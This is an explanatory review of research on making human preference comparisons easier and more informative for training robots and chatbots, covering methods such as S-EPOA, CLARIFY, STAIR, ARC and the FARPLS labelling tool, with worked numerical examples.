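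*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined local and long-term feedback for emotional-support chatbots. An AI judge estimated how far a simulated user was from having their needs met on three kinds of empathy. As in DeepMind's method, the immediate reward for a reply was the change in this estimate since the previous turn. *MICA* added a second signal based on all the changes from that reply onwards, and compared it with the same signal at the same turn in other conversations that began from the same scenario. A reply that achieves little at first can therefore still earn credit if the user makes progress later. The judge's scale also has a fixed zero point, where the user has no unmet needs, so different conversations share a reference point.

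With Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, the combination scored 84.2 on a test of long support conversations. Training on whole-dialogue scores reached 73.6 or 74.2, depending on the algorithm, and a method that used the turn-by-turn rewards without the second signal's comparison reached 78.3. The methods ranked in the same order with the 14-billion-parameter model. However, AI systems played the users and judged the replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed the same improvement.

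## How else can comparisons be made easier?

Comparing episodes can provide some of the information that marks within an episode miss, but only if raters can make the comparison. Developers can choose easier pairs, make the two options more alike, ask a different question, or help raters notice more. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on short clips of simulated robots, often with a program instead of a human rater.

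### Choosing pairs that people can judge

Clips that are nearly equal in quality are hard to compare, even when they show the same task. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), the researchers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and picked the one that better achieved a goal, such as running as fast as possible. They judged 60 pairs for each size of gap in true reward, and picked the clip with the higher reward less often as the gap shrank. As researchers on the project, they knew the tasks better than most raters would.

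The experiment varied the gap in reward, not how similar the clips looked. The two are separate, since two robots can run at the same speed with very different gaits. In He and Natenzon's formula, choices become more random when the gap in utility is small or the distance between the options is large. A developer who avoids small gaps can therefore end up with options that are too far apart, or the reverse.

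Software designed to reduce the number of labels needed often picks nearly equal pairs. It trains several reward models on the same labels, then selects the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most for people to compare. Suppose two clips are equally good, and three models estimate the gap between them as −1, 0 and 1. By the Bradley-Terry rule, they give the first clip a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of winning. For another pair with a true gap of 4, the same errors produce estimates of 3, 4 and 5, and chances of 95%, 98% and 99%. The predictions differ far more for the first pair, so the software selects it. Mu and colleagues give an approximate proof that this happens whenever the models' errors are normally distributed and equally large for every clip.

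Their own method, S-EPOA, first has the agent practise many different behaviours without any reward. It then favours pairs of behaviours with different estimated rewards, while giving some weight to disagreement between the models. The researchers tested it with a simulated rater that guessed whenever two attempts earned nearly the same reward. This rater could judge 29% to 48% of the pairs that S-EPOA chose, depending on the task, and 24% to 36% of those chosen by disagreement alone. Human labels also matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs than on pairs chosen by three other methods.

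Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, also learn from the pairs that raters skip, which Christiano and colleagues threw away. CLARIFY places clips on a kind of map. It moves two clips apart if a rater could choose between them and together if the rater couldn't, then looks for new pairs at distances where clear answers are common. The researchers compared it with a method that chooses by disagreement, using human labels for a simulated walking robot. Each method had three runs with 100 labels per run:

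| | CLARIFY | Choosing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Labels that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Reward earned by the trained robot | 421 | 266 |

Pairs that are easier to compare can be worse to learn from. In two tests with a simulated rater, when the researchers chose only the pairs most likely to have a clear answer, a robot's success at turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%, and at sweeping an object into a hole from 68% to 49%. They suggest that the chosen pairs had become too similar to one another.

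The map would also be harder to draw if the sessions involved different tasks. If raters can't compare a cushion session with either a good tower or a bad one, CLARIFY will try to place the cushion close to both towers while keeping the towers far apart. But the distance between the towers can't be greater than the sum of their distances from the cushion. The researchers trained and tested on one task at a time, so they didn't face this problem.

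*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of clips by how the robot moves. It discards clips in which the robot arm stays in nearly the same place, then looks for pairs in which the arm moves in different directions. It also steers the robot towards unfamiliar situations resembling those in the labelled clips. With both methods, average success on six simulated tasks rose from 54% to 97% with one learning algorithm and from 53% to 86% with another. Choosing pairs by movement also helped on its own. But a program with access to the true rewards supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show that people find these pairs easier to compare.

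### Questions that are easy and informative

A robot learns most from an answer it can't predict, but only if the person can answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A common method called volume removal would split the range in half by asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the owner can't tell those speeds apart. The paper also proves that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

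They recommend choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty

The second term is how unpredictable the person's answer would still be if the robot knew what they wanted. Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that the robot has two equally likely theories about what the person wants:

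| Chance of choosing the first option under theory 1 | Under theory 2 | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot is equally unsure of the answer in every row, but it learns more when the person is surer.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

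The method relies on a model of the person, here the Bradley-Terry model, and this can make comparing the tower with the cushion look like a good question. In the earlier example of a rater with two utility scales, the tower session was ahead by 1 on the scale that favours skill and behind by 1 on the scale that favours helpfulness. If the robot treats these scales as its two theories, the first predicts a 73% chance that the rater chooses the tower and the second predicts 27%, so the question has an information gain of 0.16 bits. Comparing the original tower with the improved one would gain nothing, because both scales predict the same answer.

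The robot would therefore ask about the tower and the cushion. This makes sense if the rater has one of the two scales in mind. A rater who has never decided how much skill matters compared with helpfulness is less certain than the model assumes, and may answer almost at random. Questions that reveal trade-offs are both valuable and hard because they make people weigh one thing against another. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the relevant features before the user study, so the participants had already begun to settle their priorities.

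The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the information gain, with a smaller penalty for options that differ mainly in one feature. If two clips differ by 5 units in speed and 1 in neatness, the penalty is 4 units smaller than if they differed by 3 in each. The robot stops asking when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. In tests with simulated people, it stopped at nearly the best time. But someone who only compares fast towers with slow ones, and neat towers with untidy ones, never has to decide how much speed to give up for neatness.

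### Branching from a saved state

Developers can also make the options more alike. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, start both trajectories in each question from the same state to make them comparable, as Wilson and colleagues did in 2012. The starting state can differ between questions. Using a shared starting state is part of their method, not a finding about raters.

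Two agents can also start from the same point in the middle of an episode. In the Playhouse, software could save the tower session just before the stack fell and let two agents continue from there. A rater would then compare how the two agents handled the same stack in the same room after the same conversation. DeepMind's team already had agents continue from saved situations, but didn't ask raters to compare the continuations. A text conversation branches in a similar way when a rater chooses between two possible replies at each turn.

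Branching is easy when software can restore everything that matters, but with a physical robot, somebody might have to rebuild the stack by hand. A human setter who continues the same session twice will also remember the first attempt and may give clearer instructions the second time.

The developer also has to decide how long each branch should run. A long branch gives the agents time to drift into different tasks, while a short one may end before the rater can see whether an action helped. Either way, the comparison covers only what happened after the split. If an earlier mistake made the stack unstable, comparing two attempts to rescue it won't teach the agent to avoid that mistake.

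### Comparing the same stage of a task

Two clips of the same task can still be hard to compare if they come from different stages. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, which involves gripping the handle and then pulling it. When choosing which clip did more to achieve the goal, people clearly favoured clips from later in the task. A rater might therefore prefer a clumsy pull to a perfect approach to the handle, judging how close the robot was to finishing more than how well it was moving.

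If both clips come from the same stage, the value of having reached that stage cancels out. These comparisons are also closer to the decisions a robot has to make. A robot already holding the handle has to choose how best to pull it, and doesn't need to compare pulling with approaching.

One of the researchers' theoretical examples has 100 stages with five possible actions in each. These 500 combinations of stage and action form 124,750 pairs, but only 1,000 of them, or 0.8%, are within a single stage. Random questions would therefore rarely compare two actions that the robot has to choose between.

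STAIR doesn't need a written list of stages. It learns how easily the robot gets from one situation to another, and treats situations that are easy to move between as belonging to the same stage. It then prefers pairs from similar stages on which its reward models disagree. On a simulated door-opening task, the researchers compared it with PEBBLE, a method that chooses pairs by disagreement alone:

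| Number of labels | Success with STAIR | Success with PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

These labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher total reward, so STAIR's advantage can't come from people finding its questions easier. The advantage suggests that comparisons within a stage are more useful even when the rater makes no mistakes. In a separate check, people confirmed that STAIR's pairs came from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's did.

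The Playhouse agent is in a similar position to the robot at the window. The setter decides whether the agent builds a tower or fetches a cushion, so the agent mainly needs to learn the best way to do each. A developer could learn a lot from comparing towers with towers and errands with errands. But if one agent was better at building and the other at errands, those comparisons wouldn't show which was better overall.

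### Comparing runs that use the same strategy

Agents can also approach the same request differently. An agent helping a customer might answer immediately, ask for missing details, report its progress as it works, or confirm the request before doing something irreversible. Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC* that comparing such runs directly can reward whichever style a reward model happens to score higher.

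Their method changes a common form of reinforcement learning in which an agent attempts the same request several times. A reward model scores each attempt, and the training program subtracts the group's average score. Attempts with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. Suppose that the reward model gives direct answers 2 extra points whatever their quality:

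| Attempt | Quality | Extra points for style | Score | Score minus average of all four | Score minus average for the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good direct answer | 3 | 2 | 5 | +2 | +1 |
| Poor direct answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Good clarifying question | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Poor clarifying question | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

When all four attempts are measured against one average, a good clarifying question does no better than a poor direct answer. Subtracting a separate average for each strategy removes the points an attempt gets just for its strategy and leaves the differences in quality. ARC does this by adding an instruction, such as to clarify first, to each training example, so that every attempt in the group should use the same strategy. The agent receives no such instruction after training.

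Tong and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters using three learning algorithms, with and without ARC. They tested it on five sets of customer-service tasks that require tools, and on five tests of reasoning, following instructions and general chat quality. The table gives average scores:

| Learning algorithm | Tool tasks, without ARC | Tool tasks, with ARC | All ten tests, without ARC | All ten tests, with ARC |
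|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.4 | 41.7 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| PPO | 33.6 | 38.4 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| DAPO | 34.1 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 29.9 |

ARC clearly helped on tool tasks with GRPO and PPO, but hardly at all with DAPO. ARC also includes a term that keeps the agent's output varied, so grouping by strategy may not explain the whole gain. In a more direct test, when the researchers left the strategy instruction out of a random 20% of training examples, average scores fell from 47.0 to 35.0 on one family of tool tasks and from 38.2 to 33.0 on the other. This suggests that keeping the groups consistent matters.

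A reward model judged these attempts, so the results don't show that people find runs with the same strategy easier to compare. Grouping removes real differences between strategies along with the reward model's bias. If a request is ambiguous, even a mediocre clarifying question may be better than a fluent guess, but subtracting each strategy's average hides this. So the agent has to learn some other way when to use each strategy. In ARC's training data, two language models chose a plausible strategy for each example, and people chose when the models disagreed and neither was clearly more confident.

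### Asking a narrower question

For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm putting cans into bins. Everyone named either safety or efficiency as their top priority. If one run is faster and the other safer, people with different priorities may choose different runs. Asking separately which run was faster and which was safer would record the judgments they agree on.

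The developer would then have to decide how much each answer counts, but could change those weights later without collecting new labels. Raters would also have to answer more questions about each pair, and narrower questions don't guarantee agreement. Joko and Hasibi's raters agreed more about the overall quality of a conversation than about whether a single reply was interesting.

A written rubric can set priorities before raters begin. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues at first considered knocking over a can a serious fault, but changed his mind after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can, so his earlier and later labels may reflect different standards. A rubric could have specified from the start how much a fallen can mattered.

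The labelling instructions in *S-EPOA*, for example, include a rubric for comparing four-legged robots learning to walk. If only one robot stood upright, labellers chose it. If both or neither did, they chose the faster one, and if the speeds were the same, they chose the one whose body was higher off the ground. Because the criteria were ranked, labellers never had to weigh speed against height.

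Even a rubric like this can produce circular preferences, because people can't see small differences in speed. Suppose three upright robots walk at speeds of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4, with the slower robots holding their bodies higher. A rater who can't notice differences below 0.5 will prefer the second robot to the first and the third to the second, both times because of height. But the rater can see that the first is faster than the third and will prefer it, so no set of utilities fits all three answers.

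Changing the wording of an overall question takes less work than writing a rubric, but its effects were hard to predict in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment. Each group judged 500 pairs, with 50 per person, so each pair got only about one vote per group. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether different wording made people agree more.

### Rating each episode separately

Rating each interaction separately takes far fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Lyu and colleagues' main experiment used 30 robot videos, which can form 435 pairs. Rating each video once would take 30 judgements, and comparing the ratings would give an answer for every pair.

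Some of those answers would be ties. If a rater scored 30 videos on a five-point scale and gave each score to six of them, 75 of the 435 pairs would have equal scores, even if the rater could see a difference between the videos side by side. The other answers would depend on the rater using the scale consistently. The evidence is mixed. Comparisons worked better than scores in Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, but scores worked better in Finch and colleagues' study of chatbots.

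A developer who rates sessions with different tasks also has to decide whether to adjust for the task. Suppose a tower session gets a 3 and a cushion session gets a 4, while the average is 2 for tower sessions and 4 for cushion sessions. The tower session has the lower score, but it is one point above its average, while the cushion session is only at its average. Raw scores favour an agent that had an easy task. Subtracting each task's average corrects for this, but it also hides any real difference in how well agents handle the two kinds of task. ARC makes the same compromise when it subtracts each strategy's average.

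### Helping raters notice more

FARPLS is a tool that helps people compare robot videos. It marks important moments, shows how each robot's speed, path and other features compare with those of other runs, and highlights unusual values. It also chooses the order of the pairs and tells people when their answers are inconsistent. Lyu and colleagues had 21 people use it and another 21 use an ordinary side-by-side display. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats:

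| | Ordinary display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when a pair came up again | 79% | 89% |
| Average total labelling time, without loading time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of having missed details, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, and the other three were not. People using the tool also found it significantly easier to settle on criteria and were less bored.

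The gain in consistency has to be weighed against the extra time. If each person has a fixed preference about every pair and is equally likely to slip each time, people who repeat 79% of their answers slip on about 12% of judgements, and people who repeat 89% slip on about 6%. By the measure of information that Bıyık and colleagues used, each label would then carry about 44% more information with FARPLS. Since each label also took 39% longer, the two displays would provide about the same amount of information per hour. FARPLS would still be useful where videos are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences.

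Higher consistency also doesn't show that people made better choices. The videos had no correct answers, and a tool can make people more consistent by repeatedly drawing their attention to the same features. FARPLS highlights values that are far from average, but an unusual feature isn't always an important one. If a robot takes a strange but harmless route to a can, a rater might count the route as a fault because it was highlighted. People didn't find the extra information distracting, but it might have influenced them without their noticing.

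An aid could be especially useful for comparing long sessions with different tasks, because it could put the details of both sessions side by side. A written summary might list that the tower agent stacked three of four objects, and that the cushion agent answered one of two questions correctly and fetched the right cushion. Raters would then be less likely to forget the wrong answer about the wardrobe. But the person or AI system writing the summary also decides how to divide up the events. Listing the correct answer and the fetched cushion as two successes could help the cushion agent with raters who count successes, and describing the collapsed tower in detail could hurt the tower agent.

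A developer could test whether summaries influence raters' verdicts by giving two groups of raters different but accurate summaries of the same two recordings. One summary would describe the building in more detail and the other the questions. If the two groups favoured different agents, the summaries would be influencing their verdicts. The developer could also include a few summaries with deliberate errors and measure how often raters caught them by checking the recordings.
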